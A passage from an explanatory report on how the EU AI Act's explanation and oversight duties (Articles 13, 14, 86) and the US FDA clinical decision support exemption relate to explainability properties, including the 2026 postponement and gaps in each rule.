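- Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

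Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit some of these duties for products if other safety laws give equal protection.

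One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards showing developers how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The amendment neither changed nor postponed Article 86, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it may be of little use before December 2027. The exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, not just Articles 13 and 14. Read literally, it would mean someone refused a loan today by an existing system has no right to an explanation under Article 86, though a court might interpret it more narrowly.

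US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on how it applies this test. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well its recommendations are explained. An opaque system that fails the test isn't automatically illegal, but its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective.

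The table compares these rules with the properties that Kott and colleagues distinguish.

| Rule | Closest property | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Interpretable, in NIST's sense of understanding what an output means | That users can follow the model or test it by changing inputs |
| Article 14 | Actionable, because the overseer can reject the advice | A comparison of options under the overseer's own criteria |
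| Article 86 | Explainable, applied to the decision as well as the AI | A change that would lead to a better outcome for the person |
| US exemption | Explainable to the professional | That the professional will notice when the advice is wrong |

Article 86 requires the deployer to explain what the AI contributed, which Buijsman does not. But it covers only decisions based on the AI's output. An insurer whose employees decide difficult claims without AI advice could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover those employees' rejections, so a claimant might never learn that software had singled out the claim for review.

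Articles 13 and 14 also assume that people who can interpret and override a system will do so when they should. The physicians in Pakistan were free to reject the advice, but planted errors still misled them. The US test has the same weakness. Physicians who used CORA could review its sources but still accepted some of its wrong answers.
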